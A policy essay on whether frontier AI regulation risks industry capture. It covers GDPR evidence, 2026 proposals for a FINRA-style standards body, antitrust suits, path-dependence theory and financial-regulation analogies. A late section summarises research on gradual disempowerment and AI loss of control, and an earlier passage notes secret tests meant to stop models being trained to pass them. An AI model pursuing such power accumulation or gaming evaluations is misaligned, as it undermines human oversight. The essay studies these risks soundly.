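The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), provides some of the best evidence on how a costly digital rule affects companies of different sizes. It took effect in May 2018, covers nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, and makes few concessions to small ones.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The missing new apps probably mattered more than the departures, because nobody can predict which apps will succeed, and halving the number of attempts removes some future hits. Using a model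 of the market, the economists estimated that GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

The second estimate depends on the model's assumptions and leaves out any benefit from better privacy. The count of departures is more direct, but it relies heavily on timing. Almost any app could have European users, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare with.

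In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google's and Facebook's relative shares grew.

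Overall, the drop in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. The study is therefore good evidence that a privacy rule can push customers towards large suppliers, but much weaker evidence that the shift will last.

Google and Facebook did not ask for this law, and regulators have since fined both under it. A rule can evidently favour incumbents without any capture, so Stigler's method of inferring a law's purpose from who benefits from it would mislead us here.

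Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than the app market, and an exemption can protect most small ones. But customers may still avoid exempt companies. A hospital worried about liability may prefer a model the government has reviewed, just as website owners may have felt safer with a well-known vendor.

### The proposal for an AI version of FINRA

All these questions came up in 2026 in a debate over a new American standards body for frontier AI. The usual model for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms and 630,000 registered representatives. The firms fund FINRA through fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews its rule changes (张, *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普*).

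FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, though the term is a little misleading. The law obliges nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The SEC can inspect FINRA, change its rules, hear appeals against its penalties and remove its officers. Governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry. Small firms elect three of the industry's governors, large firms elect three and medium-sized firms elect one.

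In July 2026, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI, whose developers let others download and modify their models. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that met them would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

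He openly acknowledged that the body would at first depend on AI developers to help write its tests. It would later build enough technical skill to write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

The Trump administration was already working on a plan of this kind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC, according to the Bloomberg report *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). Developers had reason to want such a regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI considered the government's recent restrictions on their new models excessive, and a standing body with published tests would be more predictable.

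Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models, but the order stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). In its absence, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning their own body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

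李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself. It had discussed candidates for scientific adviser, including Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who now advises the US testing centre, but had not approached everyone on its list.

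| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal body, not named | None |
| Who must take part | Nearly all brokers who serve the public | Nobody at first, later every developer of a frontier-class model sold in the US | Not settled |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not settled |
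| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once the tests are compulsory | None announced |

The planned authority would have almost none of the safeguards that limit the industry's control over FINRA. Its power to certify auditors would be especially important because, under the accord that the companies signed at the White House in September, each developer hires its own auditor. The same companies could end up choosing their auditors and deciding who qualifies as one.

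### The case for letting industry pay

The best argument for such a body is that it could pay enough to hire the people it needs, because civil service pay limits would not apply to it. The companies could also give it enough computing power to test models properly. The US government's own testing centre is bound by those pay limits and has a small budget.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, assesses the argument for delegating power to private experts in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The argument is that the government has much less expertise than AI developers, its procedures are too slow, and other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than an American agency. Frazier calls it serious but incomplete, because self-regulation has failed in recurring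 ways and faces constitutional barriers. In 2024, for example, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A body with no public supervisor would presumably have more trouble using compulsory powers.

The idea has attracted people who seldom agree. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation of technology, saw merit in it. This support may mean that the proposal is a sensible compromise, or that it requires so little that nobody minds. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened.

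### Shutting out small and open developers

Other critics fear that the body would protect its founders from competition. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, which should cover most start-ups and universities. But his threshold depends on what a model can do, so a start-up with 40 employees and a frontier model would face the same review as Google. SB 53's heavier duties, by contrast, depend partly on revenue.

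This is reasonable, because a model is just as dangerous if its developer has little revenue. A revenue exemption protects competition but reduces safety somewhat, and a capability threshold does the reverse. The conflict is smaller if companies pay for the reviews in proportion to their revenue. Under a 0.1 per cent levy, the company with $10 billion in revenue would still pay $10 million, but the company with $50 million would pay only $50,000.

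However, a levy doesn't compensate companies for sales they lose during a review. Suppose an incumbent sells $1 billion a month of its current model, and a new one would raise this to $1.1 billion. A 30-day review costs it about $100 million in sales, but it still earns $1 billion from the current model. A newcomer with no earlier model to sell has no revenue that month and still has to pay its staff.

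Standards can also impose requirements that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot meet. A standard might require a developer to monitor how people use its model, or to withdraw the model if testers find a flaw after release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do both. An open-weight developer loses this control once others have copied the model, and cannot regain it however much it spends. Such a standard could be justified, since the lack of control is a real risk, but it would exclude businesses that release open-weight models, and the companies writing it mostly sell access to closed models.

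A voluntary scheme that the White House agreed with the largest companies in August 2026 already provides some evidence for these worries. The government reviews a company's most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and it hasn't published the rules. Open-weight models appear to be outside the scheme, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). This could help their developers, who avoid the burden, or hurt them by sending customers towards "government-approved" closed models. Experience with European privacy law makes the second effect credible, but nobody has measured either.

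The companies' planned authority raises the same doubts. 李 writes that Meta and many open-source developers will probably not be in the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models reach the threshold. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then face rules they had little part in writing. FINRA reserves seats for small firms to reduce this problem, but this hasn't kept small firms in business. Its membership has fallen from about 5,000 firms when it was formed in 2007 to little more than 3,000 now. Compliance costs may have contributed, but so may mergers, electronic trading and the financial crisis.

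### Rules that ask too little

FINRA's record also worries people who expect an AI version to be too lenient. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving brokerage firms ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG, a consulting firm that looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, so it has an interest in finding fault, but it identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label, and FINRA labelled none in the first year.

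*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written by three former officials and policy researchers for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding to the credit ratings that bond issuers paid for before the 2008 crisis. It also mentions "composition drift", in which a board's public members acquire conflicts of interest. A public majority protects the public only if its members remain independent. The paper would allow the industry to pay for shared testing equipment, but not for defining what counts as safe.

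Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear timetable for making them compulsory. Hassabis gave no date, saying the tests should become compulsory only after they prove "effective and robust". Developers will have a large say in whether the tests meet that standard, at least until the body has its own experts.

One group of critics expects rules that are too heavy and the other expects rules that are too light, and both could be right. If a certificate cost $10 million in staff time and paperwork but every applicant obtained it, small developers would struggle to pay for it, and it would stop no dangerous model. A body that relies on the largest developers for its tests could easily end up with such a certificate, because their existing paperwork would become the standard and their existing models would pass.

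### Incumbents who don't want it

Several incumbents fought the proposed standards body, which we would not expect if it simply protected them. According to Semafor, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks had already helped persuade the White House in May to halt an earlier order on AI oversight that OpenAI supported. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* (2026) relays Politico's finding that Zuckerberg raised concerns about the proposed regulator in a call with President Trump in mid-August.

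White House officials described that call as clear opposition. But 张 cites another person familiar with the call, who said that Trump had placed it, and that Zuckerberg didn't ask him to change course, only to appoint people who shared his views on AI. A company that secured such appointments might not need to stop the regulator.

*Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the White House separately in September, and that the proposal then disappeared from view. They plausibly stopped it, but the order of events doesn't prove it, because Sacks also opposed a government regulator, preferring voluntary labels like film ratings, and an election was weeks away.

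Their reasons don't seem to include the cost of compliance, which Meta could pay many times over. In August, Zuckerberg argued that even a month's delay to releases would endanger the American lead over China. He also told the Financial Times that the United States shouldn't block Chinese models, and criticised competitors who wanted controls, according to Constantin's *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026). CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) reports that by September he was saying competition and liability gave each company enough reason to act on safety by itself.

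These positions fit the companies' interests fairly well. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all developers, so anything that slows them down could reduce its sales. Meta has been trying to catch up with the leading developers, and those developers would help write the benchmarks. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that a rule will appeal to the companies that can meet it most cheaply, and a very large company may not be one of them. But people usually believe what suits them, so we can't infer from this that anyone is insincere.

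### When cooperation on safety becomes a cartel

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the complaint centres on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

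According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. The court will have to decide whether public statements of support on the same day amount to an agreement, and the answer is far from obvious.

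The harm they allege is different from raising rivals' costs. If four leading developers all slowed down, their customers would wait longer for better models, but Meta and the Chinese developers would have an easier time catching up. A joint standard that rivals couldn't meet would make it harder for them to catch up.

American law treats requests to the government differently from private agreements. In the *Pennington* case, the Supreme Court held that companies may lobby officials together even if they want to eliminate competitors, but that a private deal to impose unaffordable wages on other mines could still be illegal. A later case is closer to the plans for AI. In 1980 a private association was about to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model safety code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and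 vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had said plastic pipes were a fire hazard, and some may have believed it. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that their campaign lacked the protection it would have had if they had been lobbying a legislature.

A federal supervisor would therefore protect the companies as well as the public. Courts have shielded much of what securities self-regulators do from antitrust claims because the SEC oversees it. Amodei asked in his essay for the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Trump then rejected the calls for regulation. If the three companies launch their authority without a government role, a developer that the authority shuts out could bring a case much like the one over plastic pipes.

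## Why dependence and favourable rules are hard to reverse

If the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning turned out to be too lenient, a government that wanted to replace it would need people who can write better tests. After years of leaving that work to the companies, it might not have any. Developers, auditors and customers would also have built their procedures around the old tests, and many would resist new ones.

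In this scenario dependence works as a ratchet, a process in which each step makes the next step in the same direction easier and the step back harder. The argument has four links:

1. An agency that can borrow expertise from developers has less reason to build its own.
2. Because it relies on what developers know, it writes rules around what they already do.
3. Companies spend money on complying with those rules, and then defend them.
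4. Leaving the arrangement becomes more expensive, so the agency keeps borrowing.

### Increasing returns in politics

The general theory behind this argument comes from the political scientist Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), which explains it with an urn holding one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance that the next is red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After ten reds in a row, it is 11/12. Almost any final mixture is possible at the start, but the first few draws largely determine it.

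Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that make the adoption of a technology hard to reverse: high set-up costs, skill that grows with use, benefits from using what others use, and a need to guess which option will win. A system for testing AI models could easily meet all four. A test suite is expensive to build, and staff get better at using it with practice. Its results are more useful if testers in other countries run the same suite, and an auditing firm will train its people in whichever method it expects regulators to adopt.

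Pierson argues that markets have some protection against getting stuck with bad methods, and that this protection is much weaker in politics. A company with a bad method loses customers, and investors will pay for a better one that takes years to become profitable. But no rival agency replaces one that does its testing badly, and voters can hardly tell when this happens. A politician who faces an election in two years has little reason to take on the burden of switching when a successor would get the benefit. People who design public institutions also often make them hard to change so that opponents can't undo their work.

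Pierson allows that a government can sometimes order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it adopted the metric system. But the main difficulty in that case was getting people to move together, and he doubts that governments will often order a switch when switching is expensive.

His article offers a theory with historical examples. American referendums give more direct evidence of how long policies last. In close state referendums since 1900, passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Increasing returns could explain this, but so could inattention. Policies that attracted less public interest seem to have lasted longer, and technical rules for testing AI would probably attract very little.

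### How well the evidence supports each link

In the biased-advice model, a regulator that defers to the developer gains less from learning the facts itself, so borrowing expertise discourages an agency from building its own. Nobody has measured this in agencies that regulate AI. The nearest evidence comes from English hospitals. PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?* (2021) summarises four years of data on 120 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Trusts that had used management consultants heavily went on to use them more, even though using consultants was associated with an efficiency loss of 3.5 to 8 per cent, depending on the measure.

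That looks like a habit, but it doesn't match the ratchet closely. The heaviest users had relatively more managers of their own, so a shortage of managers does not explain why they kept hiring consultants. The researchers suggest that the consulting firms' high status and close relationships with clients may be responsible, which resembles Kwak's account of cultural capture. The health service also still had its own experts while it was paying outsiders. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* reports that in 2026 the same team found in-house consultancy teams at local, regional and national level, and recommended making them easier to find.

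California's law requires the kind of safety framework that the largest AI developers were already publishing, which is direct evidence that AI rules follow existing practice. Any claim that dependence caused this is an inference. Legislators may have copied the frameworks because they couldn't design anything better, or because the frameworks were a sensible place to start.

The claim that leaving becomes harder over time is the least tested in AI, because the rules are so new. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a similar problem, which they call "regulatory debt". When programmers patch old software instead of rebuilding it, each new feature takes more work than the last. They think American technology policy is in a similar state, with agencies stretching laws that Congress wrote for other industries. The comparison is plausible, but they don't measure how much harder change has become. The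 debt they describe also comes from Congress failing to legislate, which can happen without industry influence.

### Why companies defend rules they never asked for

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, suggest that a policy lasts because it leads companies to make investments that then make the policy worth more to them. They point out that the common explanation, that the people who gain from a policy form a lobby, is incomplete. If farmers can organise to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organised to obtain it, so its earlier introduction doesn't explain why it lasts.

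Suppose a developer earns 10 from its ordinary business. It could reorganise around a certification rule and earn 14 while the rule is in force, but only 5 if the government repeals it. Reorganising costs the developer 3, and so does switching back. The rule costs the public 10 if the developer uses it.

Before the company reorganises, the rule is worth only 1 to it (14 − 3 − 10). Afterwards the rule is worth 7, because repeal would force the company to move back and leave it with 7 instead of 14. The rule's net cost to society, including the company, falls from 9 to 3, since repeal would now waste the cost of moving back. A politician who values a dollar of campaign money as much as a dollar of public wealth would want at least 9 to introduce the rule, which the company would not pay, but would keep an existing rule for 3, which the company would pay.

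If reorganising were free, the rule would be worth 4 to the company and cost society 6 at either time. The company would not get the rule in either case, so history would make no difference. The result also depends on the public being unable to organise. If citizens could lobby as effectively as the company, they would outbid it and get the rule removed.

Coate and Morris expect policies to last longer where companies have spent more money adapting to them, because those companies have more reason to defend them. Disclosure laws that cost little to comply with, such as California's SB 53, should create few determined defenders. A scheme that made developers build secure testing facilities, or redesign how they release models, would create more. This can protect good rules too, since a developer that has paid to meet a strict safety standard has a reason to oppose its repeal, especially if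 its rivals haven't paid yet.

Expecting a policy to last can also do harm. A government's best option might be to rely on developers' own tests for two years while it hires testers, but it might reject the idea because it fears the arrangement would never end. Coate and Morris call this kind of result political failure, because everyone could have gained from the temporary policy.

### How quickly a regulator's knowledge goes out of date

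A simple model helps to show how the pace of AI progress affects the ratchet. Let K be a regulator's stock of useful knowledge, d the share that goes out of date each year, and I the new knowledge it acquires through hiring, training and research:

K(t+1) = (1 − d)K(t) + I(t).

The stock starts at 100 in the table below, and all the figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured d for an AI regulator.

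| Share out of date each year (d) | Stock left after three years without investment | Yearly investment needed to maintain 100 | Years at that level of investment to get from the reduced stock back to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 30 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 | 4 |

When knowledge ages quickly, a regulator that neglects the subject loses almost everything, but it can catch up sooner because most of what it missed would be useless by now. However, maintaining the same stock of knowledge takes a budget five times as large when the share lost each year (d) is 0.5 as when it is 0.1. If d rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and the regulator still invests 10 a year, its stock falls from 100 to 25 within four years.

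In the equation, an agency's stock of knowledge recovers once investment resumes, so a loss of knowledge is hard to reverse only if it also reduces investment. This could happen if an agency that has learned to defer asks for less money, or if an agency without experts can't tell which job applicants are good. Relying on AI tools could also erode the skills of the remaining staff.

The right value of d depends on the kind of knowledge. A trick for getting round one model's safeguards may be useless within a year, whereas statistics, law and experience of how companies behave under inspection stay useful for decades. An agency that hires for lasting skills will fall behind more slowly than one that hires for knowledge of current models, though it will need some of both.

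Favourable rules become less entrenched when changes in technology force an agency to rewrite them from scratch more often. Suppose an agency revises its rules every two years, and each revision in the developers' favour makes another more likely, as in Pierson's urn. If new technology forces the agency to start again every four years, at most two revisions can build on each other, and the chance that the next one favours developers can rise only to 3/4. If the agency starts again every twenty years, up to ten revisions can build on each other, and the chance can rise to 11/12.

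Fast progress in AI gives a regulator more chances to start afresh, but each time the regulator will know less and need more help from developers. Slow progress makes it easier to keep up, but leaves more time for rules that favour developers to accumulate. At the present pace, regulators' lack of current knowledge is probably the more urgent problem, because governments have so far made few binding rules for frontier AI that could become entrenched.

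### Credit ratings

Financial regulators have relied on private expertise for much longer. Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. In 1975 the SEC began letting brokerage firms hold less capital against bonds with good grades from "nationally recognized" agencies. It recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch at the start and only four more over the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had left only the original three. Rules for banks, pension funds and money market funds came to depend on the same grades.

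Bond issuers paid for most ratings, which gave the rating agencies a reason to be generous, and Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to stop relying on ratings and adopt its own standard of creditworthiness.

One attempt at reform failed because SEC rules had made credit ratings essential to some bond sales. The Act made rating agencies legally liable if issuers quoted their ratings in certain offering documents, so the agencies refused permission to quote them. But SEC rules required issuers of some asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by loans such as car loans, to include ratings in these documents. Without the agencies' consent, issuers could not lawfully sell the securities. The day after the president signed the Act, SEC staff announced that they would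 not enforce the requirement, and they later extended this indefinitely. The agencies could therefore avoid the liability by continuing to withhold consent.

The rest of the reform went better, though slowly. Bank regulators replaced ratings in 2012 and 2013, partly with formulas and country risk scores from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. These substitutes were crude, but regulators could apply them without relying on a rating agency. The SEC removed ratings from its main rule for money market funds in 2015 and from a rule against market manipulation in 2023. State insurance regulators and European bank rules still use ratings, and the three large agencies still account for more than 90 per cent of outstanding ratings. Congress could change American rules, but investors had also organised their own work around ratings.

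### Banks' own risk models

Under Basel II, an international standard that took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. A model estimated the chance that each borrower would default, and a lower estimate meant a lower capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

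Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, checked the estimates by comparing German banks that lent to the same firm in the same year. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so one bank's loan could be under the new rules while another's was still under the old ones. Both banks estimated the firm's chance of default, but only estimates under the new rules affected a bank's capital requirement. Those estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

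The underestimates seem unlikely to be an honest mistake. Banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the risk was no lower, and the underestimates were largest where banks had most to gain from them. However, the banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans when they changed systems. The gap came mainly from loans they made afterwards, which fits a gradual change in how they built and used their models better than an order to falsify the figures. If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 per cent.

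The system was so expensive to set up that only the largest banks adopted it. They then increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to banks that kept the old rules. By the time the problem was clear, these powerful banks had paid for the models and were profiting from them, much as in Coate and Morris's theory.

Regulators kept the models but limited their effect. In 2017 they agreed on an "output floor". Whatever a bank's own models calculate, its total risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital it needs, can't fall below 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula would give. If the formula requires €8 million of capital and the bank's models only €4 million, the floor raises the requirement to €5.8 million, so the bank keeps just over half of the reduction. In the EU the floor is due to reach its full level in 2030, 23 years after German banks started using the models.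 A research brief for the Cato Institute, based on the German study, argues that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for stability than further complexity.

Regulators could introduce a floor because they had kept the standard formula for smaller banks, and that formula gave them a figure that did not come from the models they distrusted. A government that let developers' own evaluations replace all of its tests would have nothing similar to fall back on.

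### A captured regulator that Congress abolished

The Civil Aeronautics Board, the American agency that comes closest to passing Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, is the hardest case to reconcile with the ratchet argument. By the mid-1970s it had controlled air routes and fares for almost forty years. Airlines had bought aircraft and built networks under its rules, and most of them defended the Board. Yet in 1978 Congress passed a law to phase out the Board's control of routes and fares, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

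The Board had no authority over airlines that flew within a single state, and in California and Texas such airlines charged roughly half as much as regulated ones did for similar distances. Opponents of regulation could point to this difference, and the industry could not hide it because the fares appeared in newspapers. Economists had been writing about it since the 1960s, and Senator Edward Kennedy publicised it at hearings in 1975, when high inflation made cheaper tickets an attractive cause. Consumer groups and business customers joined the campaign. Coate and Morris's model does not include this kind of organised opposition.

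The airlines also profited less from regulation than one might expect. They couldn't compete on price, so they competed by offering more flights, many of them half empty, which used up much of the profit from high fares. United, the largest airline, broke with the others and supported reform. President Carter then appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to chair the Board. Kahn began to loosen its controls before Congress acted, so the airlines could no longer be sure of the protection they were lobbying to keep.

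But abolition required little expertise from the government. It only had to stop setting fares, which the airlines could do themselves, and another agency already handled safety. A government that found its AI testing too lenient could not solve the problem by ending the tests. It would have to replace them with something better, as the financial regulators did with ratings, and that takes people and time.

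In all three cases, reformers could see or measure the harm without relying on the industry's judgement. They could point to cheap fares in California, defaults on highly rated bonds, and actual default rates that differed from the banks' estimates. Equivalents for AI would be serious accidents, or tests that a government runs itself on models anyone can download. Different rules in different countries could also provide a comparison, as the fares in California did. But reformers achieved something in all three cases, so the cases don't show how often a captured arrangement survives.

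### Whether the loss could become permanent

The reformers in these cases worked in societies where governments depended on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve people partly because they need people's taxes, work and cooperation. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government would have less reason to listen to voters, as is already true of some governments that live on oil income. AI companies could use their growing wealth to shape policy, and the resulting policies could make them wealthier still. The paper argues that this could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, even if no AI system seeks power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes many small and often rational decisions to delegate that add up to a loss nobody chose.

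Part of their argument applies to regulators well before that point. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when people stop developing a skill because they expect AI to replace it soon. A finance ministry might refuse to train model testers for ten-year careers if it expected AI to do the testing within three years. The term I in the knowledge-stock model would then fall because of the forecast, even if it turned out to be wrong.

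They also doubt that one part of society will reliably correct another. Academics and senators could expose the Civil Aeronautics Board's failure because they did not depend on the airlines for their knowledge. If universities, journalists and legislators all came to rely on the same few companies' AI, a captured agency would have fewer independent critics.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) adds a threshold to this kind of decline. Repeated crises use up an institution's money and experts until it can no longer rebuild them in competition with far more capable AI. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach this point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. These figures depend on a threshold that Sahoo builds into the model and that no one has observed in a real agency, so they are not forecasts.

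Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose out tend to notice, organise and fight back, and countries with different institutions will not all follow the same path. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI, demanding rules to protect their work. The history of the Civil Aeronautics Board supports Jedlička on both points. But resistance can fail, and he accepts that the direct effects of the Luddites' machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a state with AI-run surveillance and police might stop a protest before it grew.

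According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and dependence need not lead to that. An AI regulator that had lost all its experts might have little influence over the companies it oversees, but it could still recover if a legislature was willing to pay for new experts and someone other than the developers could train them.

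## Whether AI policy has been captured so far

Critics on the left and the right already say that AI companies have captured the governments that should oversee them. Carpenter and Moss's test requires these critics to define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Two studies have looked for capture in AI policy, but both provide much more evidence about what companies do than about how governments responded.

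### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans who worked in Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interviewee was shown a table of ways an industry can influence policy and picked the ones they thought mattered most in AI.

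| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or sharing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to executives and engineers they admire | 7 |
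| Media capture | Influencing journalists or paying for coverage | 7 |

Only one interviewee brought up information overload. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in banking.

Most of the interviewees did not think industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warned against drawing that conclusion while the debates continued. The interviewees mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one thought developers weren't yet seeking protection from competition because they hadn't turned their models into successful products. That reason no longer applies. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

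The numbers in the table are counts of opinions, so fifteen mentions of agenda-setting don't show that it changes policy more than campaign donations, which only four interviewees thought important at the time. The interviewees also had little to say about enforcement, because the interviews took place before the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose models.

### Instances of capture in the news

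Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, defined 27 patterns by which companies bend regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports from the months around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection that the researchers had built up themselves. (Birhane and colleagues describe all 100 as coverage of the four events in an online summary, but the paper does not.)

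Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles the researchers collected and 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent respectively. The researchers had deliberately looked for articles about capture, so the Reuters figures are a fairer guide to ordinary news. But even these figures depend on what Reuters considers newsworthy, and most lobbying never makes the news.

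Two people read each article separately and marked the patterns they saw. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for 44 and none of the same for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which probably removed some obvious mistakes, but a third reader working alone might still produce quite a different count.

The patterns are also broad. One, "playing victim", is complaining in public about unfair rules, although some rules are unfair. Others cover companies that ignore or misread existing law. A company that infringes copyright may go unpunished because courts are slow, even if it hasn't influenced any official. The 249 instances are therefore leads to investigate, and many would turn out not to be capture.

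The study is more useful for showing which arguments accompany these patterns. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. When governments repeated the industry's arguments, they most often talked about competitiveness.

### Why neither study can show capture

Suppose W₁ is the public benefit from the policy a government adopted, and W₀ is the benefit from the policy it would have adopted without industry influence. The damage from capture is

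W₀ − W₁.

Wei and colleagues asked which channels of influence companies used, and Birhane and colleagues counted how often journalists described them. Neither study estimated W₀ or W₁, and Birhane and colleagues state that their results can't show whether the patterns affected regulation.

Counting the bills that fail after companies lobby against them can greatly overstate the companies' influence, because most bills fail anyway. Suppose companies lobby against 20 AI bills and 18 fail. If 17 of 20 similar bills fail when nobody lobbies against them, the lobbying stopped about one bill. That bill may have been a bad one, in which case the public gained.

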